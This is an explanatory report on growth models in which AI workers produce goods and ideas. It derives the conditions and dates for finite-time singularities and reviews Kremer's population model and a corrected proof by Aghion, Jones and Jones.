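# Finite-time singularities in growth models where AI workers also produce ideas

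## What does it mean for growth to reach infinity in finite time?

A finite-time singularity in a growth model is a definite date by which some quantity, usually output or the stock of technology, exceeds every finite value. The textbook models have no such date. Economists built them to fit the record of the rich countries, and in the United States income per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year for about 150 years, as Jones notes in *Paul Romer* (2019). A singularity appears when a modeller assumes that output can buy more AI workers, as it buys machines, and that those workers do research as well as making goods. More output then leads to more ideas, which raise output further. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on such models expects the infinity to happen, but it is still a precise property of certain equations.

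### Output, capital and ideas

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A bakery's would give loaves per day from ovens, bakers and recipes. For a whole economy the usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output and L is human labour. K is the stock of accumulable inputs, which investment can increase: buildings, machines and, in these models, AI workers. A is the stock of ideas, which economists also call productivity or technology. If α is one third, doubling K alone raises output by about 26 percent, and doubling both K and L doubles it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat production as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and interpret α as the share done by machines. When α reaches one, human labour drops out of the formula.

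Cobb-Douglas also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another, is exactly one. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcest input limits output. For example, a town that keeps buying buses without hiring more drivers soon gains nothing from the extra buses.

Capital accumulation is the process by which K grows:

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

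Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. An economy that produces 100 units, invests 20 and loses 15 to wear ends the year with 5 more units of capital. With a fixed workforce and α below one, capital growth slows because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while wear rises in proportion to the stock. Eventually investment only replaces what wears out. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, rule out capital accumulation as the main force behind long-run growth so far.

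If machines can do all the work, however, output is A·K (with σ equal to one). Each unit of capital then yields A units of output no matter how much capital there already is, so the capital stock grows at the constant rate s·A − δ. Economists call this the AK model. For the case where machines substitute perfectly for people, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

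An idea differs from a machine because any number of people can use it at once. Two bakers cannot use the same oven shelf at the same time, but both can follow the same recipe. Economists call such a good nonrival. Jones's article reviews the work of Paul Romer, who put this property at the centre of growth theory and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. One of Romer's favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of minerals, salts and sugar in water that saves children with diarrhoea. Once someone had found the right proportions, the formula could save any number of children every year.

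Romer argued that because ideas are nonrival, production has increasing returns to physical inputs and ideas together. A firm that wants to double its output of an antibiotic can build a second laboratory with identical chemists, equipment and ingredients, without inventing the antibiotic again. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the exponents on K and L add up to one, and ideas have an additional exponent, σ. If σ is one, doubling everything quadruples output. Jones grants that patents can restrict the use of an idea and that societies can forget one, as they forgot Roman concrete, but he thinks neither fact changes the essential point.

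Research adds to A through an idea production function:

dA/dt = (research effort)^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ gives the returns to research effort at a given moment. If λ is one half, four times as many researchers produce ideas only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work; growth economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role plainer:

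growth rate of A = (research effort)^λ · A^(−β)

If β is one, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce. This is called the fishing-out effect, on the assumption that the easiest ideas are found first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe economic growth as research productivity times the number of researchers. In their account, research productivity is falling and the number of researchers is rising.

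Romer's 1990 model set β to zero, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. But Jones explains that research resources have risen enormously while productivity growth has stayed fairly level, which suggests that β is above zero. In that case, a constant research staff keeps raising A, but the growth rate of A falls towards zero. Preventing that decline requires research effort to grow.

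### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most people know one equation for a quantity that feeds its own growth:

dx/dt = g·x

The increase is proportional to the size, the growth rate stays at g for ever, and x follows the exponential curve x₀·e^(g·t), where x₀ is the starting value. Hyperbolic growth changes the exponent on x:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε), with ε above zero

The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is now c·x^ε, where ε, the excess exponent, is the amount by which the exponent exceeds one. The growth rate rises with x, increasing by a factor of 2^ε each time x doubles. Exponents below one make growth slower than exponential. Ord's examples are an exponent of zero, which gives a straight line, and one half, which gives quadratic growth.

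Solving the equation takes one step of calculus. Put everything with x on the left and everything with t on the right:

x^(−(1+ε)) dx = c dt

Integrating both sides from time zero, and then rearranging, gives

x(t) = [x₀^(−ε) − ε·c·t]^(−1/ε)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks at a steady pace. Since the exponent outside it is negative, x grows as the bracket shrinks, and when the bracket reaches zero x has passed every finite number. That happens at T = 1/(ε·c·x₀^ε). The term c·x₀^ε is just the growth rate at time zero, so the result simplifies to

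T = 1/(ε × initial growth rate)

At any later date, the time left is still one divided by the product of ε and the current growth rate. So ε and today's growth rate determine when x reaches infinity, and the level of x does not matter separately.

If ε = 0.5 and the initial growth rate is 10 percent a year, the singularity arrives after 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years. The table compares this path with exponential growth at a constant 10 percent a year.

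| Size of x (start = 1) | Years for the latest doubling, hyperbolic | Years since the start, hyperbolic | Growth rate reached, hyperbolic | Years since the start, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 14% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 20% | 13.9 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 28% | 20.8 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 40% | 27.7 |
| 32 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 57% | 34.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.26 | 19.4 | 320% | 69.3 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.008 | 19.98 | 10,240% | 138.6 |

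Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before it, so the doubling times form a shrinking series (5.9 + 4.1 + 2.9 + 2.1 + …) that adds up to 20 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes 6.9 years, so the sum has no limit and x never becomes infinite. The table also shows that most of the growth comes late. After ten years, halfway to the singularity, x has only quadrupled. The twentieth doubling takes three days and ends a week before the singularity.

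The first few doublings barely distinguish the two curves. With ε = 0.1 and the same initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for the exponential. Ordinary fluctuations in economic data would hide that gap, even though only the ε = 0.1 curve reaches infinity, after a century.

The equation was used to model human population before it was used for AI. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, solve it for a model from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who called T "Doomsday" and calculated from the data available that it would fall on 13 November 2026. World population stopped following the hyperbolic curve around 1970. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applied the same mathematics to AI, using processor speed as a proxy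 for its level. Processor speed doubled every 18 months, a growth rate of 46 percent a year. Kendiukhov assumed that AI takes over its own engineering once it matches human engineers and that ε is then one, which puts the singularity 1/0.46, or about 2.2 years, after the handover. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on ε, which Kendiukhov assumed rather than estimated. An ε of 0.1 would have given nearly 22 years.

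### Type I and Type II growth explosions

"Singularity" and "explosion" are used loosely outside mathematics, so Aghion and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, also called a finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth of output is the simplest form of Type II.

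Their example of Type I is the AK model with steady technical progress. Machines do every task in the production of goods, and A rises at a constant rate g that nothing in the economy influences. The growth rate of output is then g + s·A − δ. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output (s), 5 percent of the capital wears out each year (δ), A starts at 0.5 and g is 2 percent. Output grows at 7 percent in the first year, at 17 percent after 35 years and at about 37 percent after 70. The growth rate has no ceiling, so output eventually overtakes every exponential path, but it is finite on every date. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the same behaviour with a population of robots that doubles in one year and triples in the next.

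A one-off rise in the growth rate belongs to neither type. If AI lifted growth from 2 percent a year to 30 percent and held it there, output would double every 2.3 years instead of every 35. That would overturn most of economic life within a decade, but the path would still be exponential because the growth rate would stay at 30 percent. The type of a path also doesn't determine how soon anyone would notice a change. A Type II economy with an initial growth rate of 2 percent and an ε of 0.01 has a true singularity 5,000 years away, and after a century its growth rate has risen only to 2.04 percent.

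A period of acceleration can also end in ordinary exponential growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) track the percentage by which the flow of new technology rises when the stock of technology rises by 1 percent. Growth fizzles out if this percentage is below one, is exponential if it equals one, and accelerates without any increase in outside inputs if it is above one. They stress that the percentage can change as technology advances, so a period above one may turn out to be a temporary growth spurt. If the percentage stays constant above one, the result is again the hyperbolic equation, where ε is the percentage minus one.

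Writers on AI do not always say which case they mean. Aghion and colleagues classify the view of Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the term "singularity", as Type II, and that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as Type I. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, from a strong one, where it becomes infinite in finite time. Even linear growth is enough for a weak singularity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Output can remain finite even then if physical tasks that intelligence cannot speed up hold production back.

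### Notation

Papers in this field use the same few Greek and Latin letters for different things, so assuming a symbol means the same in two papers can lead to serious errors. The table gives the meanings used throughout this report and the conflicts most likely to mislead.

| Symbol | Meaning throughout | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stock of ideas (productivity) | Efficiency of AI algorithms in Cunningham and colleagues |
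| K | Stock of accumulable inputs, including AI workers | Computing power for running AI models in Cunningham and colleagues |
| α | Exponent on K in goods production; the share of goods tasks that machines do | |
| a | Share of research tasks that AI workers do | Exponent on capital in Trammell and Korinek |
| λ | Returns to research effort at a given moment | Also a scaling factor in Jones |
| β | How fast ideas get harder to find | Share of tasks that machines do in Aghion and colleagues |
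| σ | Exponent on ideas in goods production, usually one | Elasticity of substitution in Trammell and Korinek |
| r | Returns to research, λ/β | 1 + λ − β in Ord; the excess exponent in Smith and Moore |
| ε | Excess exponent in the hyperbolic equation | Any elasticity in Cunningham and colleagues; the elasticity of substitution in the 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek |

Many papers write the exponent on A in the idea production function as φ, which equals 1 − β. This report always uses the words "elasticity of substitution" instead of a symbol, because some papers write it as σ and others as ε.

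The letter r has two definitions. One is λ/β, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord's r is the whole exponent on A in an equation where AI does all the research. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the first is 1.6 and the second is 1.3. Both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, so confusing them doesn't affect whether the model reaches infinity in finite time. It does give the wrong date, because the exponent in Ord's equation exceeds one by 0.3, not 0.6.

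## Why do AI workers who also do research make growth accelerate?

An economy with only human workers grows steadily at best. If AI workers take over its jobs one kind at a time, growth becomes faster, then accelerates, and in some versions of the model output reaches infinity at a definite date. In all five versions in the table, σ is one, λ is one unless the text gives another value, and people invest a constant share s of output.

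| Who makes goods | Where ideas come from | What output does |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human researchers | Grows in proportion to population growth |
| AI workers | There are no new ideas | Grows exponentially at a constant rate |
| AI workers | They arrive at a steady rate from outside the model | Type I growth explosion |
| People | AI researchers | Finite-time singularity if β is below one |
| AI workers | AI researchers | Finite-time singularity for any β |

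### People make the goods and the ideas

Suppose a fixed share of the population does research and everyone else makes goods. Output per person then rises only with the stock of ideas, which grows according to the idea production function:

growth rate of A = (number of researchers)^λ · A^(−β)

If researchers increase at the rate n, the first factor rises at λ·n a year, while the second falls at β times the growth rate of A. The two balance, and the growth rate stays constant, when

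growth rate of A = λ·n/β

With λ = 1, β = 2 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, ideas and income per person grow by 0.5 percent a year. Doubling the share of people in research would produce a burst of ideas and permanently raise income, but the growth rate would drift back to 0.5 percent.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, derived this version by modifying Romer's model, in which β is zero. The formula seems to fit the United States badly, since income there has grown much faster than population alone would explain. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the world's workers in research. None of these three can keep improving forever, so he thinks growth could slow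 markedly.

Growth in this economy does not accelerate, because output cannot be used to add people. In the model, the human population grows exponentially at a rate n that is the same whether the economy is rich or poor.

### AI workers make the goods

If machines and AI workers do every job in goods production and nobody has new ideas, the result is the AK model. The stock of machines and AI workers, K, grows at the constant rate s·A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is productivity and δ is the depreciation rate. Growth is exponential because each AI worker produces enough to pay for a fixed number of new ones a year.

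Growth can be very fast even at a constant rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a best guess of 10^15 calculations a second for the human brain. At the hardware prices it uses, that much computing power cost about $15,000. If such a machine did the work of an average American worker, an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year without any new technology. The calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain and gives little indication of how soon such software might exist.

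If ideas also arrive at a steady rate g from outside the model, the result is the Type I growth explosion that Aghion and colleagues use as their example. The capital stock then has an exact solution:

K(t) = K₀ · exp[(s·A₀/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1) − δ·t]

Output grows as an exponential inside an exponential. In the earlier example, where growth starts at 7 percent a year, output is 56 times its starting level after 35 years and more than 500,000 times after 70. Exponential growth at the initial rate would have given 12 times and 134 times. Output still stays finite because, although ideas make AI workers more productive, a larger AI workforce does not make ideas arrive sooner.

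An input in fixed supply can stop even this acceleration. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which production needs land, and the productivity of the machines a dollar buys doubles every two years. When robots become cheaper than people, growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. In their simplified version of the model, growth then settles at its new rate because land stays fixed. Without land, the model would produce a Type I explosion.

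### AI workers do the research

In their next example, Aghion and colleagues automate research and leave goods production to people. Output is A·L, where L is a constant number of human workers, and K now consists of AI researchers and their equipment. With λ equal to one, the two growth rates are

growth rate of A = K · A^(−β)

growth rate of K = s·L·A/K − δ

AI workers who also do research create a feedback loop. More AI researchers find ideas faster, the ideas raise the output of every human worker, and part of that output pays for more AI researchers. Whether this loop leads to infinity depends on β. The proof that it does when β is below one is short, and simplest if nothing wears out (δ = 0).

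A eventually grows faster than K and continues to do so. If A and K grew at the same rate forever, A/K would be constant, and so would the growth rate of K. But the growth rate of A is (K/A)·A^(1−β), which rises with A when K/A is constant, so the two rates cannot stay equal. If K grew faster than A, A/K would fall, which would slow the growth of K, while K/A and A would both rise, which would speed up the growth of A until A grew faster than K. Once A is growing faster, it continues to do so, because at any moment when the two rates were equal, the growth rate of A would be rising and that of K would not.

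Because A grows faster than K, the ratio A/K rises, which raises the growth rate of K. The growth rate of A, K·A^(−β), rises whenever K grows more than β times as fast as A. If discoveries are unusually rapid at first, the growth rate of A may fall for a while, but the growth rate of K keeps rising, and eventually the growth rate of A rises too.

Rising growth rates alone would give only a Type I explosion. To show that they rise fast enough for a singularity, Aghion and colleagues multiply the two rates together, so that K cancels:

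(growth rate of A) × (growth rate of K) = s·L·A^(1−β)

Since the growth rate of A is the larger of the two, its square must exceed the right-hand side. Taking the square root gives

growth rate of A > √(s·L) · A^((1−β)/2)

If the two sides were equal, this would be the hyperbolic equation with ε = (1−β)/2, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time. A grows faster than that solution, so it also reaches infinity in finite time.

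The inequality also gives the right exponent. The economy settles on a path where K grows (1+β)/2 times as fast as A and ε is exactly (1−β)/2. If β is 0.5, ε is 0.25. When ideas and output are growing by 10 percent a year, the singularity is 1/(0.25 × 0.1) = 40 years away. By the time output has risen sixteenfold, growth has reached 20 percent a year and the singularity is 20 years away. Output keeps rising even though the number of people making goods never changes, because each idea raises the output of all of them.

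If β is exactly one, the yearly increase in A is proportional to K and the yearly increase in K is proportional to A, so both grow exponentially at the rate √(s·L). If β is above one, the growth rates fall. For other values of λ, Trammell and Korinek likewise give β below λ as a requirement for a singularity.

Whether automating research matters more than automating production depends on β. If β is below one, AI researchers produce a singularity, while AI workers who only make goods produce a Type I explosion. If β is above one, AI researchers in an otherwise human economy cannot sustain exponential growth with a constant population, while AI workers who only make goods still produce a Type I explosion as long as new ideas keep arriving from some source.

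### AI workers do both

Romer illustrates his replication argument with a second antibiotic laboratory. Investment cannot carry out this replication in a human economy because output cannot buy a second set of workers. As Erdil and Besiroglu put it, AI that can substitute for people makes every factor of production accumulable. The economy can then use its output to copy itself. If the machines, the AI workers and the stock of ideas all double, output and investment quadruple while the capital stock only doubles, so its growth rate doubles.

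In the human economy, ideas grow at λ·n/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. When AI workers do the research, n becomes the growth rate of K, which is proportional to A, instead of being fixed from outside. Every new idea therefore raises the rate at which researchers multiply. A high β slows this process but cannot stop it, because the growth rate of the research workforce has no limit. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that output reaches infinity in finite time, whatever the value of β, if AI workers can replace people in both goods production and research and no natural resource runs short.

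For example, suppose four fifths of the AI workers make goods, the rest do research, and the economy invests a quarter of its output. Ignoring wear, K grows at 0.25 × 0.8 × A, or 0.2·A. The growth rate of ideas settles to 0.2·λ·A/(1+β), which is the hyperbolic equation with ε equal to one. If λ = 1, A = 0.5 and β = 3, so that research productivity falls to an eighth each time A doubles, then K grows by 10 percent a year, ideas by 2.5 percent and output by 12.5 percent. The singularity is 1/0.025 = 40 years away. If β were 1 instead, ideas would grow by 5 percent a year and the singularity would be 20 years away.

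A singularity can occur without a separate research sector. Trammell and Korinek work through a model, inspired by Hanson, in which productivity improves as a by-product of production, as it does when a factory learns from its mistakes. In this model, a singularity follows once machines do a large enough share of the tasks.

All of this depends on being able to buy every input with output. If some land or human tasks remain essential, the returns to accumulable inputs are lower and the size of β matters again.

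### When people were the accumulable input

For most of history, output may have bought more workers in a different way, by keeping more people alive. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model on this idea. Output comes from ideas, people and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α · (land)^(1−α)

Here p is population. Since people are the accumulable input, α is the exponent on them. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows whenever income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks whenever it is below, so that technology determines how many people the land supports. If α is two thirds, 1 percent more ideas supports 3 percent more people. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so the growth rate of A is proportional to p. Together, these assumptions give

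growth rate of p = constant × p

This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. Kremer points out that population would become infinite in finite time if the relationship between income and births never changed. Growth still accelerates if ideas get harder to find. With α = 2/3, λ = 1 and β = 1, ε falls only to 2/3.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people goes with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, and growth is zero at zero population, as the model requires. Regressions on three other historical data sets also show faster growth at larger populations. The last column of the table below, which uses his figures, would be constant if the model were exactly right.

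| Date | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

From 1000 onwards the fit is fairly good, except during the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the early 1600s, when population stagnated or fell. The earlier dates don't fit. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.08 percent a year between 4000 BC and AD 1 and by about 0.07 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600, although the population was many times larger in the later period. He suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have added to growth before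 200 BC. That is possible, but it means that something other than the number of inventors affected growth for most of the record.

Kremer also considered a rival explanation, in which existing ideas speed up the discovery of new ones and population has no effect. To match the history, β would have to be about −3. The doubling of the technology level A after the Second World War would then have made technology grow eight times as fast, but nothing close to that happened.

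Kremer also tests the model on regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. The model predicts that larger regions should have advanced faster because they began with more people. By 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120. But five regions make a small sample, and they differed in much besides size. When he fits the model to the Old World's density, it predicts about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas.

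### The dispute over the ancient data

Random errors in old population figures would tend to hide Kremer's relationship. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Systematic errors are more worrying. Scholars have often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people had settled by the density of modern hunter-gatherers. The slow growth in such figures may reflect people spreading into empty continents rather than any improvement in technology.

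It is also hard to use one series to confirm another, because they share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer for dates before 1500. The economist Brad De Long built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population numbers, and he cautions in a paper on the website of Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington, that agreement between the estimates does not make them correct.

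Much of the later argument centered on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Part of it was about whether growth rose smoothly, as the hyperbolic equation requires, or in a few jumps. One reply to the essay put ε at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, well below Kremer's value of one, but noted that any ε above zero still gives a singularity. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating pattern in his essays on AI, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes.

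The ancient figures are probably too weak to distinguish a smooth curve from a series of jumps. The record since 1500 is stronger, but it contains only one industrial revolution, which other theories attribute to changes in institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu give those theories some weight. They also argue that the case for acceleration through AI would still be persuasive even if Kremer's kind of model described history poorly, because that case rests on the increasing returns that follow once output can buy workers. We would then lose history as a test of the argument, and no economy has yet run on AI workers to provide another.

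### The demographic transition

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. With ε at one and growth at 2 percent a year, the formula implied a singularity about fifty years later, but population growth fell instead.

In the fuller version of his model, Kremer explains the change by the acceleration itself. Population can grow only so fast, even when food is plentiful, so income per person rises once technology improves faster than population can keep up. At low incomes, extra income means more surviving children, but beyond some level it means fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more education. After this shift, which economists call the demographic transition, output kept rising but no longer produced more people. Economic growth then depended on a rate of population growth that output did not increase, as in Jones's model.

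Erdil and Besiroglu summarise a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which argues that AI could once again let economies turn more output into more workers. Davidson estimated a 30 percent probability that growth would exceed 30 percent a year at some point this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

AI workers have no birth rate that could fall, and factories can add to their number much faster than families can raise children. But the link between output and the number of AI workers could still weaken, because people decide how much of output to invest. If they grew rich and consumed most of it, the share invested, s, would fall and the AI workforce would grow more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu think saving could rise if AI concentrates wealth among people who save a lot, or fall if people expect to be much richer later and spend more now. The incentive to do research could weaken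 too. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which AI makes inventions so easy to copy that inventors earn too little to continue, and technological growth can slow to a halt.

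## Exactly when does output become infinite, and how soon?

The models so far automate either all of a sector or none of it. In the third example from Aghion and colleagues, AI workers do some of the tasks in goods production and some of the tasks in research, and people do the rest. Output can still become infinite in finite time if a single inequality holds, and the same algebra gives the date when this happens.

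### The two equations

Goods production has the usual Cobb-Douglas form, with a constant number of human workers, and people invest a constant share s of output. Research effort combines AI workers and a constant number of human researchers in the same way, and AI workers do a share a of the research tasks. A fixed fraction of K works in laboratories. These constants affect the speed of growth but not the exponents, so a suitable choice of units removes them. If nothing wears out, two equations remain:

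dK/dt = s · A^σ · K^α

dA/dt = K^(aλ) · A^(1−β)

The exponent on K in the second equation is a times λ because λ applies to research effort as a whole. Dividing each equation by its own stock gives the growth rates:

growth rate of K = s · A^σ · K^(−(1−α))

growth rate of A = K^(aλ) · A^(−β)

More ideas make capital grow faster, and more capital speeds up discovery. But capital also slows its own growth because the human workforce is fixed, and ideas slow theirs because new ones get harder to find.

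### The condition

Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Capital then grows faster, until there is so much more of it that its growth rate is back where it started. By the equation for K, that takes σ/(1−α) percent more capital. In the same way, 1 percent more capital eventually supports aλ/β percent more ideas. A full trip round the loop multiplies the two effects:

γ = σ/(1−α) × aλ/β

If γ is below one, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before and growth slows down. If γ is above one, each round is stronger, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Multiplying out the denominators gives the condition for a singularity:

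σ · a · λ > β · (1−α)

A singularity doesn't require α or a to equal one. In Aghion and colleagues' example, α, aλ and β are all one half, so γ equals 2σ. With the usual σ of one, γ is 2 and the economy has a singularity. If λ is also one, people in this economy still do half the factory tasks and half the laboratory tasks.

When σ is one, dividing the condition by β gives a simpler version that uses r, the returns to research:

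a · r + α > 1

The table shows the share of goods tasks that AI workers must exceed for a singularity.

| Returns to research (r) | AI does 25% of research tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | None needed |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 87.5% | 75% |

Automating more research tasks can make up for automating fewer goods tasks, with each percentage point of research tasks equivalent to r points of goods tasks. If r is 0.5, automating ten more percentage points of research tasks offsets automating five fewer points of goods tasks.

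When AI workers do all the goods tasks, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so any positive a is enough, however fast ideas get harder to find. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Trammell (2023) thinks the chapter could have made general AI, which also does all the research, its headline result, though it doesn't quite state that result. Trammell also describes the case where the formula breaks down because both sides of the condition are zero. In this case, machines make all the goods and a constant number of people do all the research. Ideas accumulate more and more slowly but never stop accumulating, so the growth rate of output rises without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

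The missing share, 1 − α, could be the contribution of land or minerals in fixed supply rather than human work. Trammell and Korinek put the share of output from these resources below 5 percent. If AI workers did every job and natural resources accounted for the last 5 percent of production, α would be 0.95 and the condition would hold for any r above 0.05. Fixed land did stop the acceleration in Hanson's model, but in that model investment could not affect how fast machine productivity rose. This argument assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, and a resource that is harder to replace would eventually halt growth.

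### The date

The condition says whether a singularity occurs. To find out when, look for a path on which K is a power of A, so that the growth rate of K is always the same multiple of the growth rate of A. The two expressions for the growth rates then have to rise in step, which requires

A^(σ+β) = constant × K^(1−α+aλ)

so that K grows (σ+β)/(1−α+aλ) times as fast as A. Using this relation to replace A in the growth rate of K gives

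growth rate of K = constant × K^ε, with ε = (σaλ − β(1−α))/(σ+β)

This is the hyperbolic equation again. The numerator of ε is positive exactly when the condition for a singularity holds, and the time left is

T = 1/(ε × growth rate of K)

Nothing requires an economy to start on this path, but every economy that meets the condition is drawn towards it. The ratio of the growth rate of K to the growth rate of A itself grows at the rate

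(σ+β) × growth rate of A − (1−α+aλ) × growth rate of K

which is negative when K is growing too fast for the path and positive when K is growing too slowly. An economy that begins with plenty of investment and few new ideas would see the growth of capital dip before it accelerated, and its singularity would come later than the formula suggests.

Aghion and colleagues state the condition but give no dates. The dates in the next table are calculated from the formula, with σ, aλ and β all equal to one, no depreciation, and capital initially growing at 10 percent a year.

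| Share of goods tasks AI workers do (α) | ε | Initial growth of ideas | Initial growth of output | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 200 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | Never |

The four economies look fairly similar on the first day. By year 15, capital's growth rate is 40 percent in the first row and 16 percent in the second. In the third, it is still below 11 percent and reaches only about 13 percent after 50 years.

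Output grows 1 + ε times as fast as capital on this path, so a reader who knows only the growth rate of output can calculate the same T as (1+ε)/(ε × growth rate of output).

Trammell and Korinek find the threshold more quickly by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. With σ equal to one, this makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(aλ/(1−α) − β). The exponent is positive exactly when a singularity occurs, but it is too large to give the right date. In the second row of the table it equals one, while the correct exponent on A is one third, so the shortcut would put the singularity about 13 years away instead of 40. The error arises because capital is proportional to output only if growth is steady. When output accelerates, capital lags behind because it was built from past output. Trammell and Korinek offer the calculation as intuition for the condition and refer to a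 separate proof by Trammell.

Investing a larger share of output, s, makes capital grow faster, but s does not appear in ε. A higher s therefore brings a singularity sooner, but as long as s is constant and above zero, its value does not determine whether one occurs. Seth Benzell, who reviewed the chapter by Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, thought the assumption of constant saving was the chapter's main weakness. In his own models, young workers save out of their wages and retired people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls, in some cases by enough to lower output. Trammell and Korinek are less worried. They analyse an economy where machines substitute perfectly for people, and find that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption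 as they get richer.

Suppose the saving rate s shrinks as a power of output. If AI workers do everything and σ, λ and β equal one, the singularity survives as long as s falls by less than a factor of ten for every hundredfold rise in output. In an economy nearer the threshold for a singularity, a slower fall in s would be enough to prevent it.

### The error in the published proof

The condition is correct, but the proof that Aghion and colleagues published in 2019 is not. They began by multiplying the two growth rates together, as they had when AI did all the research and people made all the goods. With partial automation the product is

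s · A^(σ−β) · K^(aλ+α−1)

and K cancels only if aλ happens to equal 1 − α. To get rid of it, Aghion and colleagues took the case in which A grows faster than K, so that A must eventually be larger, and put A in the place of K. That is legitimate in an inequality. The mistake came when they added up the exponents on A and wrote the total as γ − 1. The exponents actually add up to σ + α + aλ − β − 2.

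In the paper's example, with σ equal to one, γ − 1 is 1 but the correct total is −0.5. The argument then shows only that the growth rate of A stays above a floor that falls as A rises, which could be true even in an economy whose growth was fading away. Knowing that A grows faster than K doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much faster.

Trammell found the error. Jones's website now has an annotated copy of Aghion and colleagues' chapter, in which a margin note beside the last line of the proof marks the step as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct proof, "Growth given Cobb-Douglas Automation". The online copy had already corrected five errors when Trammell began his evaluation, and he found five more. He thought none of them overturned the central conclusions, but that they made it harder to trust any result a reader had not checked. The three economists replied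 that they agreed with all their evaluators' points.

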